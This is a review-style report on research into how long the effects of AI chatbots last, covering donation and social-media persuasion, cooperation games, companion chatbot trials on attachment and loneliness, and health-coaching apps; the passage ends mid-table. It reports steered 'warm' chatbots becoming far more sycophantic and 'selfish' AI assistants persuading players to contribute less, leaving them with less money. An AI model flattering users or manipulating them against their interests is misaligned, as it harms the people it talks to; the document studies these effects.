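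The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser, and those who donated also gave more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. These facts are about the action, so the AI's success doesn't contradict the weaker effect of facts about the issue on petition signing.

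About four and a half months later, with no persuader present, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked how much of it they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. People who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more.

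The follow-up could have missed a small remaining effect on donations. If the effect had faded as much as the AI's effect on political attitudes, of which 14% remained after ten months, about 3 of the 21.3 pence would have been left. The follow-up would probably have missed an effect that small. Even the estimate of the immediate effect had a margin of error of 4.7 pence, partly because the control group had only 341 people, and dropout usually makes a later estimate less precise. But the follow-up would almost certainly have detected an effect of 20 pence, so the result is good evidence that most of the effect had gone.

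The comparison between the two kinds of persuader is more precise because both groups were large. The AI's lead was 14.7 pence at first and 5.0 pence at the upper end of the later interval, so roughly two-thirds or more of it had disappeared. Some people may have felt they had already done their share for Save the Children, in which case the first donation would have reduced the second.

An AI conversation about giving doesn't always change what people give. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions. This AI was instructed to advise people on the choice, whereas the AI in the Save the Children study was trying to raise money. The larger sum may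 also have mattered, and so may the lottery, since most entrants expect not to win.

### Cutting down on social media

Spending less time on social media is a repeated act, because people have to resist opening the apps every day. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, recruited 2,719 British and American users, who spent about three hours a day on social media on average. About 82% wanted to spend less. Each person had a conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI interviewer, which took one of four forms:

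- Change talk drew out people's own reasons for cutting down, a technique from a form of counselling called motivational interviewing.
- Decisional balance gave equal attention to the advantages and disadvantages of cutting down.
- Direct persuasion presented research, argued that people should cut down, and pressed them to commit to a specific rule.
- The control conversation was about how people spent their time, without any attempt to change it.

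People predicted their future use immediately after the conversation and reported their actual use more than two weeks later. The table gives the differences from the control group.

| Conversation | Immediate rise in motivation | Predicted cut in daily use | Reported cut in daily use | Reported cut as a share of the predicted cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | 0.52 SD | 25 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.44 |
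| Decisional balance | 0.21 SD | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.82 |
| Direct persuasion | 0.43 SD | 39 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.61 |

SD means standard deviations. The last column shows the intention–behaviour gap in this experiment. It is not a persistence ratio, because nobody measured people's social media use in the first days after the conversation. The reported cuts after change talk and decisional balance are only just distinguishable from zero, so the differences between the shares may be due to chance.

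Change talk raised motivation at least as much as direct persuasion, but people reported a cut about twice as large after direct persuasion. As with the petitions, the conversation that most changed people's attitudes was not the one that most changed their reported behaviour. Direct persuasion also irritated people more, but it worked no worse than the gentler conversations, which suggests that reactance was not strong here.

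It most likely succeeded because it pushed people to make concrete arrangements. They were more likely than the control group to report setting rules for themselves and using their phone's built-in controls. Setting a time limit on an app takes one action, and the limit can keep working for months. The reported cut of 24 minutes is close to the 22 minutes that people saved with the limit-setting feature in the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song.

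The minutes in the table are all participants' own estimates. A participant who had promised an AI that she would cut down might remember her use as lower than it was, or not want to admit that she had failed. Chopra and colleagues therefore asked iPhone users for screenshots of their recorded screen time, and 444 people sent valid ones. Reported and recorded time had a correlation of 0.53, even though the iPhone's social category excludes YouTube and Reddit and includes messaging apps.

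This correlation shows that heavier users tended to report more use, but it is weak evidence for the effect. If everyone in the persuasion group had understated their use by 20 minutes a day, the correlation would hardly have changed, yet misreporting would have accounted for 20 minutes of the 24-minute effect. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects on reported and recorded time, but with so few screenshots they could easily have missed one.

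Choices involving money also give only partial support. After change talk, people were willing to pay $0.82 more for a year's access to an app blocker than the control group's $3.00. Direct persuasion had no clear effect. That doesn't confirm the reported cut, but it doesn't contradict it either, because someone who uses the free controls on her phone has less reason to buy an app.

People's reports of whether they followed an AI's advice are even harder to interpret. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people reported following advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with an AI. But someone who reports following advice to go to bed earlier might have done so anyway, and a control group that received no advice cannot report following it. Measuring bedtimes in both groups would allow a comparison.

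Luettgau and colleagues also found that the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being (*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*). People may have followed the advice less than they said, or followed it without much benefit. Well-being is also a different outcome from behaviour, so the result doesn't rule out a change in behaviour.

### Repeated choices in games and simulated shops

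Laboratory tasks avoid errors of memory because a computer records each choice. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, had 1,283 people play a game in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute to preventing a flood. If the group contributed an average of at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept the rest as real money. If not, there was an 80% chance that they all lost their tokens for that round.

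In every round, players in some groups made a first choice, chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. The assistant argued for contributing either more or less, and in half of these groups it tailored its arguments to how cooperative the player had seemed in an earlier test.

| Assistant | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group reached the target, out of five | Average bonus |
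|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 tokens | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Cooperative | 6.62 tokens | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative, tailored | 6.57 tokens | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish | 5.62 tokens | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish, tailored | 5.41 tokens | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistants had their clearest effect on players' behaviour in the first round. The effect then faded within the same session, although the assistants kept arguing. Players stayed engaged, as the share who wrote to the assistant did not fall significantly and the number of messages stayed fairly stable.

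The selfish assistants' effect lasted through all five rounds, and their users ended up with less money. Møller and colleagues think this may mean that selfish behaviour is easier to entrench than cooperation. But the selfish assistants usually suggested cutting contributions by two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding about one. Groups without an assistant also contributed more than 6 tokens per player on average, so many players had little reason to give more. A fairer test would have both kinds of assistant suggest equally large changes, in a game with as much room to raise contributions as to lower them, and would end with some rounds without any assistant.

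A study using a simulated shop found a more hopeful result over a longer period. In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 576 Americans chose between pairs of equally priced products, one of which had less packaging. Some first talked for at least five minutes with a speaking avatar: a beluga whale, an imitation of Greta Thunberg or Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. Others used a text chatbot or had no conversation. Each of the four avatars increased low-packaging choices by 0.40 to 0.61 out of four compared with no conversation. The text chatbot had no effect.

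About two months later, 287 people returned. Those assigned to the whale still chose 0.66 more low-packaging products than the control group, while the effects of the other avatars were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The direct comparison between the whale and the other avatars was also not statistically significant, so these results don't show that the whale's effect lasted longer than theirs.

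The study also doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. The researchers offered another session with the same avatar between the two measurements, and technical problems left them with usable records of it for only a small part of the sample. The later effect may partly reflect that second, more recent conversation. Nobody received or paid for the products, so the choices were neither single acts with lasting consequences nor repeated purchases. People may have learned which answer was expected in the task without changing how they shop. When the researchers asked in the first session how much of a bonus people would give to a climate cause, none of the avatars detectably changed the amount.

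## Weeks of chatbot use: appeal, attachment and well-being

Most people in those experiments talked to the chatbot only once or twice, but users of a companion app may talk to the same chatbot every day for months. They may tire of it, as the novelty account predicts, or come to miss it when it is gone. Several trials have followed people through days or weeks of regular conversation. These trials measured self-reported feelings much more often than behaviour, and most collected no data after the conversations ended.

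### A dial for warmth

The most informative of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how friendly and personal a chatbot was with its users. It recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, they talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The warmest version joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and acted as if it cared about the user. The coldest was formal and impersonal.

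Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers trained to make replies more relationship-seeking when added to the numbers the model computes at one stage of processing text. They used five settings: adding all of the vector (+1) or half of it (+0.5), subtracting half (−0.5) or all of it (−1), and leaving the model unchanged (0). Users also can't easily override the steering. In simulated conversations, asking a steered model to act more like a friend or a tool barely changed its behaviour, but the same request shifted models given only written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale.

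In separate tests, turning the warmth dial from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably also had one that agreed with them more, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and to a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who had a first conversation stayed to the end, and dropout rates did not differ between the groups.

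The table gives the average for the two warmer versions minus the average for the two colder ones. Ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful it was, whole month | 0.2 points |
| Feeling understood by it, whole month | 10.3 points |
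| Sadness that the week's conversations were over, whole month | 6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, last session | 5.8 points |
| Emotional health, last session | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, last session | 0.04 standard deviations |

The differences in helpfulness and in both kinds of health could easily be due to chance.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys.

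Within the month, the warm chatbots lost 62% of their advantage in engagingness over the cold ones, so a company that tested only first conversations would have greatly overestimated their appeal. About half of the loss came from people tiring of the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from people getting used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. A company that tracked only users of the warm version would miss this second change.

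Even at the start, appeal and attachment peaked at the +0.5 warmth setting and were lower at +1. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was at about +0.3, so ordinary chatbots were already close to the most appealing setting.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress, which was how strongly people agreed each week that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished. It rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. They were also about to lose a task that paid £12 an hour, which may explain part of the general rise. Distress was higher with the warm chatbots, and pay can't explain this difference because everyone earned the same. The gap between warm and cold chatbots also widened over the month, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045).

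In a good friendship or marriage, too, the excitement fades while the attachment grows. Kirk and colleagues argue that their result is different because people felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, especially if it was a warm one. On average, though, people with a warm chatbot still felt more understood than people with a cold one.

The researchers also estimated trends in how much each person liked and wanted the chatbot. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency forming.

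The 23% figure is based only on the direction of each trend, so a person whose sadness rose by two points counts the same as one who was distraught. The pattern was also common among people with cold chatbots. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person develops it for every 23 who use a warm chatbot rather than a cold one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies a rate of about 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. The rate was about 27% among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and about 18% among those who discussed politics with a cold one. The first group is the closest to real users of companion apps.

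### Choosing to say goodbye

The researchers added a test of behaviour because the sadness ratings were self-reported. After the last task, they told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their AI or leave immediately. The wage was fixed, so time spent saying goodbye was unpaid, but 44% chose to do it. Separation distress averaged 66 points among those who said goodbye and 36 among those who left, which suggests that the choice partly reflected attachment.

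Saying goodbye also partly reflected manners. Some people do so even in ordinary chatbot conversations, as De Freitas and colleagues found, and the announcement of a shutdown is a natural occasion for it. Goodbyes were most common at the +0.5 setting, but they were also frequent with the coldest chatbot. As a result, the trial found no overall difference between warm and cold versions on its one behavioural measure of attachment. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

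### One conversation compared with twenty

A separate study by the same team gave 1,506 other people a single session with one of the five versions, followed by a month without it. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high after that session as after four weeks of use, which works out at roughly 28% of people saying goodbye after the single session. This fits the idea that attachment grows with use, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Those who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be more sociable or more patient than those who sign up for one conversation. Each study did randomise the comparison between warm and cold versions, but the finding that people with more separation distress had a stronger wish for AI companionship does not come from a randomised comparison.

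The single-session study tested persistence by measuring people again after a month without the chatbot. By then, a warm conversation had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship (1.3 points) or on emotional and social health. The month-long study measured the 5.8-point increase in that wish in its last session and did not follow up, so nobody knows whether people still wanted more AI companionship a month later, or whether they found any.

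Each week, Kirk and colleagues also had the chatbot talk with participants about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results could show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade, but the team has left them for a separate paper.

### Well-being during weeks of use

With 95% confidence, warmth changed emotional health by no more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, and it improved social health by no more than 0.10. Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood straight after each conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank over the month. Every group talked to an AI, so these comparisons don't show whether talking to one affects well-being.

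The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. The politics group seemed to have improved compared with the single-session study, while the emotional group had stayed the same. If so, the emotional conversations did no harm but took up time people could have spent better. This interpretation relies on comparing two studies to which people were not randomly assigned.

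In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing the *New York Times* word games. The games are a good active control because they also involve typing alone on a device every day. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ detectably between the groups. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could have missed a modest effect on loneliness.

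Talking with people may reduce loneliness more than talking with a chatbot. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year students texted every day with either a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend" or a randomly chosen fellow student. Loneliness fell only among those who texted with a fellow student.

The joint MIT and OpenAI trial is larger but harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. On average across all nine combinations, people were slightly less lonely by the end but also socialised slightly less. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, the trial had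 no group without a chatbot, so both changes might have happened anyway.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally at the end of the month. These associations are small, and the researchers did not randomise the time. They set a minimum of five minutes, and participants chose whether to stay longer. As in a survey of users, the extra time may therefore not have caused these differences, even though the data come from a randomised trial.

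### Memory matters less than repetition

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving a chatbot memory of its users, which companies often expect to improve retention, had no detectable effect on how engaging people found the chatbot or on their health. Memory shifted their view of it from tool towards friend by only 3 points. People did notice the memory, rating how well the chatbot seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it.

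*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial from September 2026, tested the same assumption over five days. Each day, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships with other people. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user from a long survey, and a third's had no information about the user. Closeness to the chatbot averaged 4.2 and rose equally in all three groups, by about 0.15 points a session.

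The researchers attribute the rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone had five sessions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effects of other changes over the same days. For example, people might rate a chatbot more highly by the last session because they have learnt how to use it.

Memory did affect one behaviour, the disclosure of personal information. The rate of disclosure grew faster among people whose chatbot remembered them, although their own ratings of how much they had disclosed were no higher than other people's. A company's message logs would therefore show an increase in engagement that a survey of the same users would not detect.

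Five days of chatbot advice also seemed to affect how comfortable people were asking other humans for advice. In the memory group and the group without personalisation, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. People whose chatbot used the survey profile showed no such fall for friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a profile feels less like a human adviser, and so is less likely to replace one. They did not test this explanation, and they measured comfort rather than whether anyone stopped asking friends for advice.

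In both trials, personalisation had little effect on attachment. People in *Tailored to you* found the chatbot more useful each day, whereas in Kirk's trial ratings of helpfulness stayed level overall and fell in the emotional conversations. Five days may be too short for people to tire of a chatbot, and the trials also used different models and topics.

People may carry their attachment from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions chat once a week with a generic chatbot. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. The study had no comparison group of people without a companion, so it can't show whether long experience with companions speeds up this convergence.

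Attachment to a chatbot doesn't always lead to dependence. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 149 people either used a chatbot for emotional conversations or carried on as usual. Attachment rose significantly among the chatbot users, but dependence did not.

### Loneliness as a cause and a consequence

Surveys of companion users can cover a year or more, which no trial has done. But their results are hard to interpret because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* (2025), people asked what time of day they turned to chatbots usually answered "When I'm alone."

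Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, but lonely people use them more because they have nobody to talk to. Of 100 lonely people, 40 are heavy users, and of 100 people who aren't lonely, 10 are. Then 40 of the 50 heavy users (80%) are lonely, compared with 60 of the other 150 people (40%). In a survey, heavy users would be twice as likely as the others to be lonely, even though chatbots had made nobody lonelier.

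*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports a 12-month study that surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly, so that the researchers could see which change came first. They found signs of influence in both directions, but on different measures. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader scale of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

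The two directions could reinforce each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends use companions intensively, see even less of other people as a result, and grow lonelier. But chatbot use that comes before loneliness doesn't necessarily cause it. A woman whose relationship ends in March may be talking to a chatbot every night in April and feel isolated in June, and the breakup could explain both.

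The longest survey of a single product has several limitations. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, but reached only 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so at follow-up. Those who used it more intensively at follow-up had lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for well-being at the start. Spending less time with other people in person seemed to explain most of this link.

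However, the survey asked about time with other people only at follow-up, together with current chatbot use and current well-being. It therefore can't show whether the chatbot replaced friends or people turned to it after losing touch with them. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing by then, many because they had left the recruitment platform, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues statistically corrected for this dropout, but the correction can't remove every bias.

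### Taking the assistant away

Random assignment lets researchers test whether chatbot use affects loneliness, because chance rather than loneliness decides who uses the chatbot. Researchers can't easily assign people to years of companionship with a chatbot, but they can take one away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 American ChatGPT users, blocking one group's access to more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks and the control group's for one day.

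Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This group also reported meeting more people in person, and the difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks. Most had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so they had not lost a companion. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT.

Participants' social contact began to rise within days of losing the assistant, so if using it had reduced their contact, the reduction was not permanent. But people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day did not benefit more from the break, which doesn't fit the simple idea that time with AI replaces time with people. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

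Two weeks after access returned, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the group that had taken the long break, but there are two reasons to doubt that this is a lasting effect. First, the long-break group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with less than $6 for the control group, and accordingly fewer of them dropped out. By the end of the two weeks, 86% were still answering, compared with 74% of the control group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, and an alternative analysis of the results at the end of the break gave similar estimates. Second, the participants knew they had given up AI for two weeks and may have expected to feel better for it.

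After the break, the long-break group reported using AI considerably less than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no detectable difference in messages, sessions or minutes. The reduction may still be real, because the records leave out other assistants and people who didn't share them. But people may also have changed how they thought of their habits more than the habits themselves.

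### Demand for the product and benefit to the user

A chatbot can have two different lasting effects. It can increase demand, so that people want or use it more than they otherwise would. It can also benefit them, so that they are less lonely or see more of their friends, whether or not they still use it. A company's usage data will pick up only the increase in demand.

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots increased people's stated wish for AI companionship but did not improve their health. After the break from AI, by contrast, people were less lonely, but there was no detectable change in their recorded use of ChatGPT. Neither trial followed people for long enough to establish what happens in the long run.

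What people say they want may also overstate what they will do. Guingrich and Graziano paid people to use Replika or play word games every day. Four weeks after the payments stopped, they asked 65 people from each group whether they had carried on. Only 22% of the Replika group had continued at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group. At the time of the follow-up, 9% were still using Replika and 40% were still playing word games.

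This is the closest any of these trials came to measuring use after the prompting stopped, although it relies on self-reports and both products remained available. It counts against the idea that three weeks with a companion chatbot is enough to get most people into the habit of using it. But these people had not sought out a companion, and the *New York Times* games are unusually good at getting players to return each day. It also doesn't contradict Kirk's result, since people can want to use a warm chatbot more than a cold one but less than they want to do a crossword.

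Higher demand isn't necessarily bad for the user, either. Someone may return to a chatbot because she enjoys it, as she might return to a novel, without expecting it to make her healthier. The trials tested general-purpose or companion chatbots on mostly ordinary adults, so they provide little evidence about systems designed for therapy or about people in crisis.

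## Adaptive health coaching during and after the programme

Unlike a companion chatbot, a health coach usually has a goal outside the conversation, such as getting people to walk more or stop smoking, so its developers have a reason to measure behaviour as well as use. Many measure behaviour only while the coach is running, with methods that can show whether a single message works. Evidence that a message works is easy to mistake for evidence that the whole programme works or that its effect will last.

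### How a micro-randomised trial works

An ordinary trial assigns each person to a group once. A micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every moment when the system could send a prompt. A well-known example tested HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bursts of activity, on 44 adults for six weeks. The trial worked like this:

1. Choose the decision points, the moments when a prompt might help. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), HeartSteps had five a day: the morning commute, lunchtime, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. Each participant set the exact times.
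2. Check whether the person is available. The app sent nothing to people who were driving, had just been exercising, had turned the suggestions off or had no internet connection. In the data behind *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024), which cover 37 of the participants, people were available at 6,137 of 7,629 decision points, or about 80%.
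3. Randomise. An available person had a 30% chance of getting a suggestion to walk, a 30% chance of getting one to break up a spell of sitting, and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Someone who was always available would therefore get three suggestions a day on average.
4. Measure the next short-term outcome, which for HeartSteps was the number of steps in the following 30 minutes. A window of 5 or even 15 minutes would have been too short for people to act on a suggestion, as *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), a later paper with the same main title, explains.
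5. Compare the decision points with and without a prompt, using only those at which people were available:

average effect of a prompt = average steps after a prompt − average steps after no prompt

The app sends prompts at random times, so the two sets of half-hours should be alike on average. Each person also contributes to both sets dozens of times, so a few dozen participants can be enough. If the app were more likely to send prompts on sunny days, the analysis would have to give more weight to the rarer combinations, such as a prompt on a rainy day.

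The outcome can be measured later when the prompt calls for it. HeartSteps also had a 50% chance each evening of asking people to plan the next day's activity. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the outcome for this part was the following day's step count.

### HeartSteps at the start and over six weeks

People took an average of 253 steps in the half-hour after a decision point without a suggestion. The table shows how many more they took after a suggestion.

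| Type of suggestion | Effect at the start | Average effect over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 167 steps (66%) | 35 steps (14%) |
| To walk | 271 steps (107%) | 59 steps (24%) |

Walking suggestions had a statistically significant average effect, but the average effect of all suggestions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps, which is unsurprising because people can follow them by standing up.

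The effect shrank quickly. It began at 66% and averaged 14%, so if it declined along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, it would have reached zero after about four weeks. The same line would put it below zero for the last two weeks, but this may result from assuming a straight line rather than from the suggestions making people walk less. Researchers would expect the effect to fade if people get used to the suggestions or find them a burden.

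### Why the effect of a prompt is not the effect of the programme

Here are invented figures for one HeartSteps user:

| | Steps in the half-hour after a suggestion | Steps in the half-hour after no suggestion | Effect of a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 420 | 250 | 170 |
| Week 6 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

By week 6, the suggestions no longer have any immediate effect on a user, but she now walks 150 more steps in the half-hours without one. The app may have helped her form a habit, so that she no longer needs the prompts, or she may be walking more because spring has arrived. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because everyone in it had the app. It randomised whether a suggestion was sent at a given moment, and estimating the effect of the whole programme would require a group who never received it. Home energy reports showed a similar pattern, as households responded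 less to each new report while their total saving grew.

The immediate effect of a prompt can also overstate a programme's benefit. If a suggestion at half past five gets someone to take the walk she would otherwise have taken at half past six, her steps in the next 30 minutes rise but her total for the day stays the same. An increase of 35 steps after each of three daily suggestions therefore doesn't show that HeartSteps adds 105 steps a day.

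A longer trial does not solve this problem. HeartSteps II, a successor with overweight but otherwise healthy adults in California, lasted a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from ten of the trial's participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their main data were missing. Such detailed records are useful for studying how engagement and walking interact in one person, but people who keep supplying data for a year are probably unusually committed.

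### Four weeks of watching a fitter self

Gains from a different kind of AI prompt shrank less within a month. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, before each exercise, participants watched a short video in which AI had put their own face on the body of someone fitter. They did as many crunches as they could and held a wall-sit (a squat with the back against a wall) for as long as possible. A comparison group did the same exercises without the videos.

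In the fourth and final week, the video group had improved since the first day by about 28 percentage points more than the comparison group for crunches and 31 more for wall-sits. The video group improved faster at first, but after about two weeks its rate slowed towards the comparison group's. Enjoyment and interest also peaked within the first week, then fell. The researchers suggest that the novelty wore off, but that people had by then adopted the fitter self as their own standard.

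The videos continued until the last day, so the study can't show whether people would have kept to that standard without them. Only 15 of the 31 participants were still active by then. In the comparison group, those who stayed had enjoyed the exercises more at the start than those who left, which would tend to make the videos look less effective than they were. But the researchers describe assigning people to groups according to their physical condition, not purely at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Doing more crunches in a daily test also doesn't show that people were more active for the rest of the day.

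### What remains after activity programmes

*Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity* (Zeng, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives the best overview of what happens after a programme ends. It covers 17 randomised studies, with 8,990 adults, that measured activity at the end of a digital programme and at least once afterwards. Most of the programmes were websites, and the rest used apps, wearable devices or a mixture. The table gives effects as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

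| Time of measurement | Studies | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the programme | 9 | 0.14 | 0.001 to 0.281 |
| Up to 3 months later | 8 | 0.16 | −0.012 to 0.333 |
| 3 to 6 months later | 3 | 0.15 | −0.039 to 0.336 |
| More than 6 months later | 5 | 0.13 | −0.002 to 0.264 |
| Longest follow-up in each study | 13 | 0.13 | −0.010 to 0.260 |

Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the estimates barely change, so this doesn't show that the benefit disappeared when the programmes ended. The ratio of 0.13 to 0.14 (0.93) isn't a reliable measure of persistence either, because different studies contribute to each row and every interval runs from about zero to twice the estimate or more.

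Zeng and colleagues also tested directly whether the effect faded. Across the follow-ups, it fell by an estimated 0.01 per month, which could easily be due to chance. If the decline were real, an effect of 0.13 would disappear in about 13 months. If the programmes build habits, longer ones should have larger lasting effects. They did not clearly do so, but this comparison was also imprecise.

All the effects are small. If daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000, an effect of 0.13 is about 390 steps a day. This is only an illustration, since the studies measured activity in many different ways, often by asking participants. Zeng and colleagues rated only one of the 17 studies as having a low risk of bias.

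Some of the effect remaining at these follow-ups may come from continued use of the technology. Zeng and colleagues counted a programme as over when its scheduled delivery ended, but the original studies often did not make clear whether people could still open the website, wear the tracker or receive reminders after that.

A Danish trial had a clearer end to access and a much longer follow-up. In *Digital Health Intervention for and Long-Term Health Outcomes of a Divorce Cohort*, Hald, Fallesen and colleagues (2025) studied an online programme for recently divorced people. They randomly assigned 1,031 people to 12 months of access and 825 to no access. They used national registers to follow both groups for five years after their divorces, losing only the 3% who died or emigrated.

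People with access filled 28% fewer prescriptions for mental health medication, an average of 3.4 compared with 4.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 48% fewer, so the true effect could be tiny. The count began at the divorce, so it includes the year of access. Primary care visits and hospital stays did not differ overall. Some differences appeared in individual years, but with so many comparisons a few could be due to chance. The programme was not a chatbot, and a course that helps people through a divorce may have lasting benefits without creating any habit.

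### What remains after health chatbots

Few studies of health chatbots follow participants after the programme ends. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies. Of the 33 that measured a change in health behaviour or a related outcome, only five had a follow-up after the programme. In the review, 82% of all comparisons favoured the chatbots, but this includes differences too small to distinguish from chance, and fewer than half of the 33 studies were randomised trials.

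Two of the five studies measured stress and found no consistent reduction up to 12 weeks after an eight-week programme. A third followed smokers for a week after a single conversation. Their confidence in quitting rose by 0.56 standard deviations, but their readiness to quit rose by only 0.17, which could be due to chance. The other two, on smoking and eating disorders, had longer follow-ups.

In a more recent trial, *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 285 people in Hong Kong either to a waiting list or to use ten short chatbots, one a day, on subjects such as stress and loneliness. The chatbots followed fixed rules, and users chose from prepared answers. The table compares this trial with the two longer follow-ups in the review by Fu and colleagues, with all effects in standard deviations.

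| Programme | Outcome | Earlier effect | Later effect | Was access withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking app with clinic visits, 24 weeks | Not smoking | 1.74 at 24 weeks | 1.24 at 52 weeks | Unclear |
| Chatbot with an online eating-disorder programme, 4 weeks | Symptoms | −0.41 at 12 weeks | −0.20 at 24 weeks | Unclear |
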